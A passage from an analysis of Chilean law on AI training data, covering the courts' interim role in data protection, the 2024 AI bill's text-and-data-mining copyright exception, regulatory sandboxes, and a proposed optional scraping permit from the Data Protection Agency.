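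Until then, the accountant would mostly have to rely on the courts. Magliona, Reyes and Lisoni (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, describe the civil courts as the main data protection regulators until the Agency starts work. The accountant could also file a constitutional action for the protection of personal data, one of the remedies listed in DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Chile*.

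### Training data in the AI bills

The 2024 government bill covers training data in only a few provisions, such as its data management rule for high-risk systems and its ban on scraped face databases. CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation on the bill, lists "privacy and data governance" among its guiding principles. None of these provisions specifies when a developer may copy ordinary personal data, such as the accountant's profile. The OECD's summary of the 2023 motion doesn't mention the collection of training data.

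The 2024 bill's last article would create a copyright exception. It would let people copy lawfully published works without permission or payment to analyse large volumes of text, sound or images statistically, as long as this isn't a disguised way of exploiting the works. A professional profile is both a text and information about the person who wrote it, so a developer who copied one under this exception would still need a lawful basis under data protection law.

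The bill's sandboxes would have the same limit that Viollier sees in the European ones, because an exemption from AI fines doesn't make the data processing lawful. Chile would have one advantage, since its Data Protection Agency would enforce both the AI law and the data protection law and could give developers a single answer.

Viollier describes his permit as something organisations could choose to apply for, so it may be compatible with the government's substitute amendment, which promises AI development without prior authorisation. It could leave developers free to scrape at their own legal risk, while offering certainty to those who accepted the Agency's conditions.
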